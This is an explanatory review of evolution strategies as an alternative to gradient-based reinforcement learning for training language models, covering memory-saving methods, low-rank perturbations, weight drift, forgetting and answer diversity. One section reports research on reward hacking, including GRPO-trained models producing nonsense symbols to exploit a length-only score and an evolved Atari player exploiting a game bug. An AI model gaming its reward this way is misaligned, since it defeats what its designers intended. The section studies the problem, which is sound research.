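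In a curved landscape, a perturbation lowers the score by σ²K/2 on average. With billions of weights, random perturbations have nearly identical lengths, so much of this loss is shared by all candidates. Subtracting the mean score removes the shared part, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. The measurements support this account, since a direction that did relatively well at a small σ usually also did so at a large one, even when all the large perturbations made the model worse.

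When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller σ values of 0.0001 and 0.00025 on Sudoku, more candidates beat the current weights, but training made much less progress. The model's accuracy jitters over weight changes much smaller than a normal perturbation. This jitter hides the real differences between directions when σ is small, and curvature hides them when σ is large.

If the jitter adds a random error of size s to each score, the signal becomes

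α‖∇F‖ / √(‖∇F‖² + ½σ²K₂ + s²/σ²)

where K₂ is the sum of the squared curvatures. The best σ is the fourth root of 2s²/K₂. Four times as much jitter therefore calls for only twice the σ.

At this σ, most candidates should be worse than the current weights. Suppose 100 directions are equally curved and the gradient accounts for little of the spread in scores. The average candidate then scores about five standard deviations below the current weights. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that at least one of 30 candidates beats the current weights is around one in 100,000. An efficient search can therefore produce mostly bad candidates, but so can a search whose σ is far too large.

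### When the update becomes the ordinary gradient

So far, the question has been how noisy the update is. Sarkar and colleagues asked where it points on average, as if the number of candidates were unlimited. Their theorem, by which the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, makes three main assumptions:

- The fitness is smooth within some fixed distance of the current weights.
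- Farther away it may jump, but neither the fitness nor its gradient grows faster than some power of the distance.
- The length of the weight vector and the length of the gradient don't grow with d. Networks usually need rescaled weights to satisfy this.

Under these conditions, the perturbations stay within the smooth region, and their typical length, σ√d, shrinks as the network grows. The fitness function therefore becomes closer to linear over the distance they cover.

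If σ is larger, the average update can grow without limit even on a smooth function. Take the fitness w₁ − ½w₁‖w‖² at w = 0, where the slope for w₁ is 1. Averaging over the perturbations changes this slope to 1 − ½σ²(d + 2). For a million weights, 1/√d is 0.001, and the slope depends on σ as follows:

| σ | Slope of the smoothed fitness |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | −49 |

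In the last row, ES moves w₁ in the wrong direction. Each of the million weights adds only a tiny amount to the error, but all the contributions have the same sign.

The theorem weakens the claim that ES can capture information that the gradient misses. In a large network with a smooth loss and a small σ, ES gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, even though their σ of 0.002 was almost four times 1/√d.

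If the fitness counts correct answers, however, its ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an ES update that matched it would teach the network nothing. The network did learn in the Sudoku experiments, which used a σ of 0.001, about 80 times 1/√d. With σ that large, the theorem doesn't show that ES was just doing ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't prove that the experiments were in the unstable range either, because it describes how σ should change as networks grow and doesn't set a limit for any one network.

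### How many directions matter?

The idea that fine-tuning involves few directions is older than the recent work on ES. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that language models can be fine-tuned almost as well when a small set of numbers controls all the changes to the weights. Malladi and colleagues report that fewer than 200 numbers are enough in some cases. This makes a low effective rank more plausible but doesn't establish it, because a few good directions may be enough to improve a model even if the others are steep enough to make noise harmful.

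Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether larger models need larger populations. They took models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, perturbed each in 240 random directions, and scored the perturbed models on three tasks. They calculated how much the best of N perturbed models would improve on the original. The improvement levelled off at an N of 30 to 40 for every model size, and for a small enough σ the best of 30 always beat the original.

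The levelling off is weak evidence because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the best of N random draws improves slowly as N grows for almost any distribution. The success of the best candidate also doesn't prove that few directions matter, since half of all random directions lead upwards on a straight slope, whatever the number of weights. Some of the improvement may also be luck on the particular questions. The experiment does suggest that the total curvature around the original models is low enough that small perturbations are fairly harmless.

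Liang and colleagues also noticed that the training reward often rose, peaked and then fell, with both ES and GRPO. They reproduced this in a model with 128 directions, of which 16 were steep and the rest nearly flat. The search improved quickly along the steep directions, while noise slowly built up along the flat ones until it outweighed the gains. Larger populations reduced the decline. Real training can also move into regions with different curvature, so this explanation is possible but not established.

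*Neural Thickets* (2026), by Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola, found that good solutions for many tasks lie close together around the weights of a pretrained model. The paper suggests that pretraining leaves the model in a broad region of low loss, where only a few directions matter for each task. Both this paper and the experiment of Liang and colleagues looked near the original model's weights, where Dailey and colleagues also found many better candidates. The finding that nearly all candidates are worse applies only after training has made the easy improvements.

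### What remains disputed

*Hyper-ES* argues that perturbing all the weights of a large language model is ineffective and unstable. It proves that as the number of parameters grows, even the best-aligned of a limited number of random directions becomes almost perpendicular to the gradient. Dailey and colleagues' formula implies the same, but *Hyper-ES* treats the useful part of the update as negligible, while Dailey and colleagues found that it can outweigh the harm from the noise. Both expect the weights to drift far in irrelevant directions.

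Researchers also disagree about how many candidates an update needs. In the Sudoku experiments, the gain per update stopped growing at around 30 candidates. A higher learning rate raises this number because noise does more harm to each update. Cho and Han calculated that for a smooth score and a fixed total number of mirrored pairs, many updates with few pairs each should have about the same effect as a few updates with many pairs each, if the learning rate is proportional to the number of pairs per update. Their calculation holds only as long as the weights don't move far.

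Scores that count correct answers need somewhat larger populations because both members of a pair can get the same score, and the pair then contributes nothing. Cho and Han measured how often this happened on school mathematics problems. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 problems per update, 19 per cent of pairs tied, so the chance that two pairs both tie is less than 4 per cent. In all 12 combinations of model and batch size, five pairs were enough to give a 95 per cent chance that at least one did not tie.

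Most of this evidence comes from models that gradient descent had already trained. MeZO worked only when a prompt made the new task resemble the text prediction that the model had learned in pretraining, which suggests that pretraining creates the favourable landscape. Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 candidates per update, and concluded that this requires large populations. The MNIST classifier learned from random weights with 16 candidates, but it had only 60,000 weights and a much easier task.

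## Can evolution strategies train large language models?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in fine-tuning, it learns particular skills, such as solving mathematics problems. Evolution strategies (ES) that change all the weights can compete with reinforcement learning at fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion weights. Pretraining with ES is much harder. In one experiment, pretraining a very small model with ES took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as with backpropagation.

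Most fine-tuning studies compare ES with GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO trains a model on questions with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, choosing words at random according to its probabilities. A program scores the answers, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Backpropagation then makes the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, and a clipping rule keeps each change in probability small. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need PPO's critic. If all eight answers are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

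### MeZO and the memory problem

Backpropagation takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold the activations, the gradient and Adam's running averages as well as the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, Malladi and colleagues measured 12 times as much memory for fine-tuning with Adam as for just running the model. Their method from 2023, MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer), avoids this by using one mirrored pair of perturbations per update:

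1. Pick a random seed, generate noise from it, and add σ times the noise to the weights. Measure the loss on a small batch.
2. Generate the same noise again and subtract it twice, which gives the opposite perturbation. Measure the loss on the same batch.
3. Add the noise back once to restore the original weights.
4. Divide the difference between the losses by 2σ, multiply it by the learning rate, and subtract that multiple of the noise from the weights.

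MeZO never stores the full perturbation, so training takes about as much memory as running the model. On one GPU with 80 gigabytes, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while Adam could train one with 2.7 billion. The comparison left out ways of reducing backpropagation's memory use, such as recomputing activations. The changes MeZO makes during fine-tuning also take little space to store, because a seed and one number per step are enough to recreate them. For 20,000 steps on a model with 66 billion weights, the seed and numbers take less than 0.1 megabytes.

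The best version of MeZO came within one percentage point of Adam or beat it on 7 of 11 language tasks. On some of the others it was far behind. It scored 69.6 per cent on CB, a test of drawing conclusions from short texts, while Adam scored 83.9. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a smaller model trained with 16 examples per category. MeZO averaged 64.8 per cent over six tasks, and gradient training averaged 73.0.

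MeZO usually needs tens of times as many steps as gradient training, according to *FZOO* (2025), which proposes a faster version. But each step takes much less GPU time. For a model with 30 billion weights, Malladi and colleagues needed half as many GPU-hours with MeZO as with Adam, though they note that this depends heavily on the implementation.

Most of these tests used the ordinary differentiable loss, so the main reason to give up the gradient was to save memory. MeZO can also maximise accuracy directly, which backpropagation can't do. This raised accuracy from 32.0 to 68.6 per cent on a task of sorting questions by type. MeZO reached 94.3 per cent with the ordinary loss, because that loss also changes when the model's confidence changes slightly.

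### Perturbing every weight

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026, first released in 2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used ES on tasks where the model is scored only after it finishes its answer. They trained all the weights with a population size of 30, a perturbation scale of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005. They converted the scores to z-scores but left out mirrored pairs, ranking and Adam. Each candidate always chose the most likely next word, so differences between scores came only from the weights.

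Each worker keeps one copy of the model and perturbs it layer by layer with noise generated from a seed. After testing the candidate, the worker generates the same noise again and subtracts it. This avoids storing thirty copies, which would take up 420 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight. The final update is also applied one layer and one seed at a time, so the only extra memory is for the noise of a single layer. *DART-ES* (2026), a later version that weights easy and hard problems differently, uses a similar procedure.

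The main test was the Countdown number puzzle. The table compares ES with the best of five reinforcement learning variants for each model. Qwen and Llama are families of open models from Alibaba and Meta, respectively.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
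| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES beat reinforcement learning on all seven models using the same settings throughout, although Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. But the reinforcement learning results depended heavily on the implementation. On the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one implementation of GRPO scored 14.8 per cent at best and another scored 27.8. That 13-point difference is larger than ES's lead on six of the seven models, so a still better implementation might close much of the gap.

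In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, a separate group (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a smaller difference. They tuned both methods on a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights, using only 200 training examples per task.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
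| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

With 300 updates, ES led by 4.1 points on Countdown and by 1.5 to 5.2 points on the other tasks. The newer model may partly explain the change from the earlier results, since it scored much higher with both methods. But when Hoy and colleagues trained one model on all four tasks in turn, 300 updates per task made it much worse at the earlier tasks.

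Qiu and colleagues also compared ES with published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning for mathematics. On MATH500, three versions trained with ES scored 76.6 to 80.6 per cent, the three published models scored 78.0 to 80.6, and the original model scored 53.0. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, ES scored 39.7 to 41.2 per cent and reinforcement learning 40.0 to 44.4. ES was therefore competitive in mathematics but not clearly better. These baselines are stronger than those for Countdown because their developers had tuned them specifically for mathematics.

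ES improved scores more on two kinds of puzzle. On ARC-AGI, a test of finding the rule behind abstract patterns, it raised the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent. On Sudoku, it raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent. Qiu and colleagues compared these scores only with those of the original models, so the results don't establish whether ES teaches these tasks better than GRPO.

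Thirty candidates are enough, most likely because few directions in a pretrained model's loss landscape are noticeably curved. Even so, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that standard ES often takes many GPU-hours, so training is slow for anyone with only a few GPUs.

### How EGGROLL makes candidates cheap

A GPU is fastest when it loads a weight once and uses it for many inputs. If 1,000 candidates each have their own version of every weight, the GPU spends most of its time fetching or generating numbers instead of multiplying them. Having each candidate answer hundreds of questions avoids this but keeps the population small. EGGROLL, by Sarkar and colleagues, builds each perturbation from far fewer numbers, so every answer can come from a different candidate.

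Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. With perturbations of rank r, EGGROLL works as follows:

1. For each candidate, draw two thin matrices of Gaussian noise, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns. The perturbation is E = ABᵀ/√r.
2. Multiply all the candidates' inputs by the shared matrix W in one large operation.
3. Add each candidate's own correction, using the fact that (W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r)A(Bᵀx).
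4. Score the candidates, and add the sum of their perturbations, each multiplied by its score, to W with a suitable learning rate.

Step 3 computes the correction without building the full matrix E. Suppose r = 1, A is the column (1, −2), B is the column (0.5, 1) and x is (2, 1). Then Bᵀx is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the correction is σ times (2, −4). Multiplying x by the full matrix E gives the same result but takes more computation.

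The saving is much larger for a real layer. An ordinary perturbation of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs about 16.8 million random numbers, one for each entry. A rank-one perturbation needs 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192, which is 2,048 times fewer. At two bytes per number, the noise for 1,000 candidates takes 16 megabytes instead of 33.6 gigabytes. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL can train at up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model, and about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES with large populations.

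Although each perturbation has low rank, their sum usually doesn't. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner has rank one, and so does a matrix with a single 1 in the bottom right corner. Their sum has rank two, the most a 2 × 2 matrix can have. The sum of N perturbations of rank r can have a rank of up to Nr, so 4,096 rank-one candidates are enough for a full-rank update of the layer described above. In LoRA, by contrast, the entire learned correction has low rank.

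### Is rank one accurate enough?

The entries of a rank-one perturbation are not independent, since all 16.8 million of them come from 8,192 random numbers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out how much this matters. If the fitness is linear over the range of the perturbations, the variance of the update is proportional to

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

while ordinary ES has only the first two terms. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer and r = 1, the extra term adds just 0.098 per cent.

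Low rank can also bias the average update. The bias is zero if the fitness is quadratic, and otherwise it is roughly proportional to σ²/r for small σ. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a fitness function where rank-two updates move towards a peak but rank-one updates move away from it. But that example uses σ = 1, a thousand times the usual value for language models. In two small blocks of a real model, the average update pointed almost the same way as the backpropagation gradient at every rank they tested, with a cosine of about 0.98. In full training runs, rank 8 did not reliably improve on rank 1, and each update took 12 to 25 per cent longer.

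They also sped up EGGROLL. The released program tests mirrored pairs, so each random direction takes two evaluations. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests only one member of each pair and uses the average score of the other candidates as the baseline. In about 29 hours, LOO-ROLL made 523 updates to a model with 14 billion weights, while EGGROLL made 200. LOO-ROLL scored 52.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 44.7 for EGGROLL.

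With the same number of evaluations and updates as the other method, LOO-ROLL used twice as many directions per update and halved the error in each update, but the scores were almost the same. The gain therefore came from making more updates rather than more accurate ones. This fits Dailey and colleagues' finding that the improvement per update levels off at around 30 candidates.

### Reasoning models and whole-number weights

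Sarkar and colleagues mostly fine-tuned RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. A transformer stores more intermediate results as its answer gets longer, while RWKV's state stays the same size, which leaves memory for more candidates. On one GPU, with a model of 1.5 billion weights, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. In the same training time, EGGROLL reached 35 per cent on Countdown, compared with GRPO's 23 per cent. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K with a model of 7 billion weights.

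On Qwen transformers, however, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL probably led on RWKV partly because that type of model suits it unusually well.

The largest RWKV model had 14 billion weights. Twelve hours of training on 32 GPUs raised its score from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 problems. On HMMT, another competition, its score rose only from 11 to 13 per cent. GRPO was not tested at this size because Adam would have taken too much memory. Other gradient-free methods have been used on larger models. MeZO has been applied to a model with 66 billion weights, and CMA-ES to adapters on one with 32 billion.

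EGGROLL can also train models whose weights are whole numbers. Developers often round weights to 8-bit integers (int8) to save memory, but this can damage the model. After Sarkar and colleagues rounded the 7 billion weights of an RWKV model to integers between −127 and 127, the model could not solve any of the GSM8K problems. They then used EGGROLL to train it to match the original model's word probabilities, and it could solve some of the problems again.

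Small updates to integer weights disappear in rounding. If each update should add 0.2 to a weight, every one rounds to zero. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) describes a method called Quantized Evolution Strategies, which carries the rounding error over to the next update. The third update then brings the total to 0.6, which rounds to 1, so the weight changes. The lab, where Qiu works, has also used ES to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

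### Pretraining from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues designed a small recurrent network for the pretraining experiment. It had 6 layers of 256 units, and all its weights were 8-bit integers. It had no activation functions, so its only nonlinearity came from clipping results that fell outside the int8 range. The network learned to predict the next character of a text. Each update used 16 text sequences and up to 1,048,576 candidates, all on a single GPU.

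The best version reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A transformer with the same number of layers and units, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58. A population of 2, as in MeZO, did much worse than the larger populations.

This is a weak baseline, because the transformer was tiny and used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Both scores are also poor compared with the 1.42 bits per character that the recurrent network reached in the 2012 gradient clipping experiment, though on a different text. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, and that much computation could have trained a far larger network with backpropagation. The result does show that ES can pretrain a network that backpropagation can't train directly, and that ES can learn more from a fixed amount of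 text with extra candidates.

### When every candidate gets the same score

MeZO works with a single mirrored pair, while Qiu and colleagues used 30 candidates. Cho and Han argue that the difference comes mainly from the scores, not from a minimum population size. MeZO's usual loss changes slightly with every perturbation, while counts of right answers can tie. They estimate the chance that a pair ties as

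1 / √(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where B is the number of problems, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two candidates' results on the same problems. For B = 16, p = 0.47 and ρ = 0.42, the formula gives about 19 per cent, which matches their measurements. Using four times as many problems halves the chance.

Ties are much more common when the model almost always fails, and the formula no longer works in that case. Suppose a model solves 0.2 per cent of the problems, as the one on ARC-AGI did before training. If successes are independent, a candidate gets none of 16 problems right 97 per cent of the time, and all 30 candidates get none right 38 per cent of the time. Using 200 problems per candidate would cut the chance that all 30 score zero to about 6 in a million. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers would also help. GRPO has the same weakness, since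 a group of eight answers from this model would contain no right answer 98 per cent of the time.

The scaling of scores also matters, because z-scores can make training collapse in very small populations. For each question, EGGROLL subtracts the candidates' mean score, then divides by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Unlike in GRPO, a question on which nearly all candidates get the same score can't gain extra influence from its small standard deviation.

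### Searching only a few numbers

*Hyper-ES* uses gradients to find useful directions and CMA-ES to combine them. It starts with up to ten GRPO runs of seven updates each, on different subsets of the training data. Each run produces a small change to every part of the model. CMA-ES then sets two numbers for each run's change to each part, one for how much of the change to discard and one for how strongly to apply the rest. With ten runs and 48 parts, that makes 960 numbers.

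The resulting models scored about 1 per cent higher on six mathematics tests than models trained with GRPO on adapters, and used 10 per cent fewer gradient updates. That comparison leaves out the computation CMA-ES uses to test each combination on 600 problems.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) reduced the search to between one and eight numbers. They used TinyLoRA, an adapter that changes every layer along fixed random directions and trains only one set of strengths for those directions, shared by all layers. With so few numbers, they could use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. It uses the model's predicted scores and uncertainties for untested settings to choose the next one to test.

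They compared Bayesian optimization with GRPO on the same adapters, using ten language models with up to 8 billion weights. When there were up to four numbers to train, Bayesian optimization matched or beat GRPO overall and used about 30 per cent as much training computation. It could also optimize the accuracy of the model's most likely answer, while GRPO has to train on randomly sampled answers. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it needed about 2,000 answers on average to pass GRPO's final accuracy on that measure, while GRPO used 101,000.

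However, the advantage varied by model. With two trainable numbers and randomly sampled answers, Bayesian optimization beat GRPO by 4.9 points on GSM8K for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. For the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models, the difference was at most 0.2 points. GRPO can also train larger adapters, where Bayesian optimization becomes less effective because its statistical model has too many dimensions to cover.

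## Do networks trained without gradients turn out different?

Evolution strategies (ES) and gradient-based reinforcement learning often reach similar accuracy on the task they train for, but the resulting networks can differ in how well they tolerate changes to their weights, how much they forget and how varied their answers are. The clearest difference is that ES moves a language model's weights around a hundred times as far as GRPO does, and almost all of that movement is random drift.

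### Tolerance of weight noise

ES maximises the average fitness of the weights around its centre, so it should tend towards solutions whose fitness drops little under small random changes. Suppose fitness near one solution is 10 − 500w² and near another is 9 − 5w², where w is the distance from the peak. With a perturbation scale σ of 0.1, w² averages 0.01, so the first solution averages 5 and the second 8.95. The second is therefore better by ES's measure, although its peak is lower. With σ = 0.01, the averages are 9.95 and 9.00, so the first is better.

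Lehman and colleagues saw this effect on a landscape with two weights, where the path to the best solution gradually narrowed. Finite differences followed the path to the end, but ES with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many of its candidates would have landed off the path.

They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make the simulated humanoid walk, using ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm. When they added random noise to the weights of policies with similar scores, the ES policies' scores fell much less than the others'. The genetic algorithm also perturbs weights at random, but it selects each network for its own score, not the average score of its neighbours. This suggests the averaging matters, not just the absence of gradients. However, the genetic algorithm used much smaller perturbations than ES, which may explain part of the difference.

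It is less clear that ES makes language models robust in this way. In the Sudoku experiment by Dailey and colleagues, the model became more sensitive to perturbations as ES training went on.

### Four billion weights on a random walk

Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using either ES (100 updates per task) or GRPO, and compared the resulting weights. ES moved the model 87 to 107 times as far from its starting weights as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for ES. The changes ES made to each weight matrix also had a higher stable rank (around 1,100 versus 60 to 103 for GRPO), which measures how many independent directions a change involves.

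The distance follows from the noise in each update, which has a typical length of about α√(d/N), where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and N the population size. Every update uses new noise, so successive updates point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add up. After T updates, therefore,

squared distance = α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With d = 4 billion, the formula matches their measurements almost exactly:

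| Updates | Distance from the formula | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula assumes that the scores carry no information, so the distance is a very poor measure of how much the model has learned. The useful part of the movement is too small to noticeably change the total. After 100 updates, the model has moved slightly less than the length of the perturbation used to test a single candidate, which is σ√d, or about 95 at the paper's σ of 0.0015.

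The random walk also explains why the ES and GRPO weight changes are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Yet when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, the mixtures did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the difference between the two models lies in directions that hardly affect the score, so mixing them does little harm.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in four other models. ES moved these models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. They could undo most of the ES changes, starting with the smallest, before accuracy on the training task fell noticeably. In the two models they examined more closely, 72 and 80 of the 100 largest changes were in the normalization layers. Hoy and colleagues found that the random-walk formula fits badly in those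 same layers, so some of the real learning may take place there.

### Does ES make a model forget?

Drift that doesn't affect the training task may still damage other skills. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first reported evidence of this in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used evolution strategies to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles, and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. When they trained with GRPO instead, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

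Hoy and colleagues found a smaller loss. Over the four tasks, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with ES and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. They ran GRPO without its optional KL penalty, which helps keep the model's word probabilities close to the original's, so the penalty can't explain GRPO's stability.

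Training with ES also reduced accuracy on a task the model had already learned. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5 to 64.9 per cent under ES while the model learned the other three tasks, though the runs differed widely. Under GRPO it rose slightly. In a single run with a Llama model, it fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent under ES and again rose under GRPO. These losses under ES came with only 100 updates per task, and 300 per task did far more damage.

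*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), from the same lab as Qiu, argues that the damage is often temporary. In one Countdown run, the HellaSwag score fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and then recovered completely. GRPO also caused forgetting. When it was used to train a model on logic problems, the model's score on school mathematics dropped sharply. Still, across several models and two training tasks, the median change in earlier skills was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

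They then changed only the population size. With 30 candidates, Countdown training lowered the average score on six other tasks by 5.2 points. With 128 candidates the score fell by 0.6 points, and with 256 it rose by 0.3. This is consistent with the random-walk formula, in which about four times as many candidates halve the drift.

Ba and colleagues report that ES doesn't necessarily cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a much larger training set than Abdi and colleagues used, and tested them on five other tasks. Averaged over those tasks, single-answer accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.5 points under ES and by +0.7 to +2.3 under GRPO. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set. But Schweighofer and colleagues also used only 200 examples and nearly eliminated the forgetting with a larger population, so overfitting probably isn't the whole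 explanation.

The studies also differ in how far the models drifted. The random-walk formula gives a typical change per weight of α√(T/N). If the changes follow a bell curve, the share of small changes that Ba and colleagues report implies a typical change of about 0.0008.

| Experiment | Typical change per weight | Effect on other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.0008 | −0.5 to +1.5 points on average |
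| Hoy and colleagues, 100 updates | 0.0014 | MMLU −0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, 500 updates | 0.0020, at the usual α of 0.0005 | HellaSwag about 10 per cent below its best |
| Hoy and colleagues, 400 updates | 0.0027 | MMLU −3.7 points |

The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but ES seems fairly harmless while the drift is small and risky once it becomes large. The same distances don't apply to GRPO, because its changes are not random and damage general skills more than ES changes of the same size.

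Larger populations take more computation, so Schweighofer and colleagues propose pulling the weights back towards their starting values θ₀ after each update:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

With α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, this pull undoes half a per cent of the total change in the weights at each update. The random walk levels off at about 0.0009 per weight, because the pull grows with the distance from the starting weights until it balances the new noise. With 30 candidates, the pull reduced the average drop on other tasks from 5.2 points to 1.0, while the gain on Countdown shrank only from 45.3 points to 43.8. Training took 1 to 2 per cent longer.

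### Is ES less prone to reward hacking?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Qiu and colleagues report that ES resisted it in an experiment on concise answers. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on two questions and tested it on eight others, with four runs for each setting. They scored each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so for the capital of France, any five characters scored as well as "Paris".

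Models trained using GRPO with no KL penalty, or a very small one, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. Models trained using ES reached similar scores without a penalty and didn't produce nonsense. Their scores also varied much less between runs.

They give two possible reasons. GRPO chooses each word at random during training, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high score, and it then makes that symbol more likely. ES needs a whole neighbourhood of weights to score well, and the weights around a freak solution usually score badly.

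The second argument only rules out narrow hacks. If a whole neighbourhood of networks exploits the same flaw in the score, ES will tend to move there. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained Atari players with a simple evolution strategy, and one player found a bug in Qbert that earned it close to a million points. The robots in Mania and colleagues' experiments that learned to stand still to collect a bonus were also trained with a gradient-free search.

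The conciseness result is weak evidence for a general claim because it covers only one model and one score that is unusually easy to exploit. Schweighofer and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, and they leave the effect of ES on safety and alignment to future work.

### A wider range of correct answers

If a program can check answers, a model can try a problem many times and needs to be right only once. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

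Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5 per cent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 27.5 per cent and its average pass@32 is 90 per cent. If training changes the two probabilities to 90 per cent and zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@32 falls to 50 per cent, because the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

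GRPO often has this effect. It makes correct answers more likely in proportion to how often the model already produces them, so common solutions increasingly replace rare ones. Ba and colleagues compared it with ES at roughly equal computation. The table shows averages over six tasks for the first three models, which they trained on GSM8K, and over four mathematics tests for the last, which they trained on harder problems.

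| Model | pass@1: original / GRPO / ES | pass@32: original / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better on single answers in all four cases, and ES did better with 32 attempts. The differences are mostly small. The third model barely changed under ES and got slightly worse at GSM8K, the task it was training on, so its broad coverage may just be a result of learning little.

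In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that ES can add new solutions as well as preserve old ones. They tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and ES typically overtook reinforcement learning once the models had more than two attempts at a problem. On three mathematics tests, they compared two versions of a 7-billion-weight model, one trained with ES and a published one that another group had trained with reinforcement learning. The ES version solved 84 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 24 that the original had solved. The reinforcement learning version gained 52 and lost 106. On over a quarter of those 106, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

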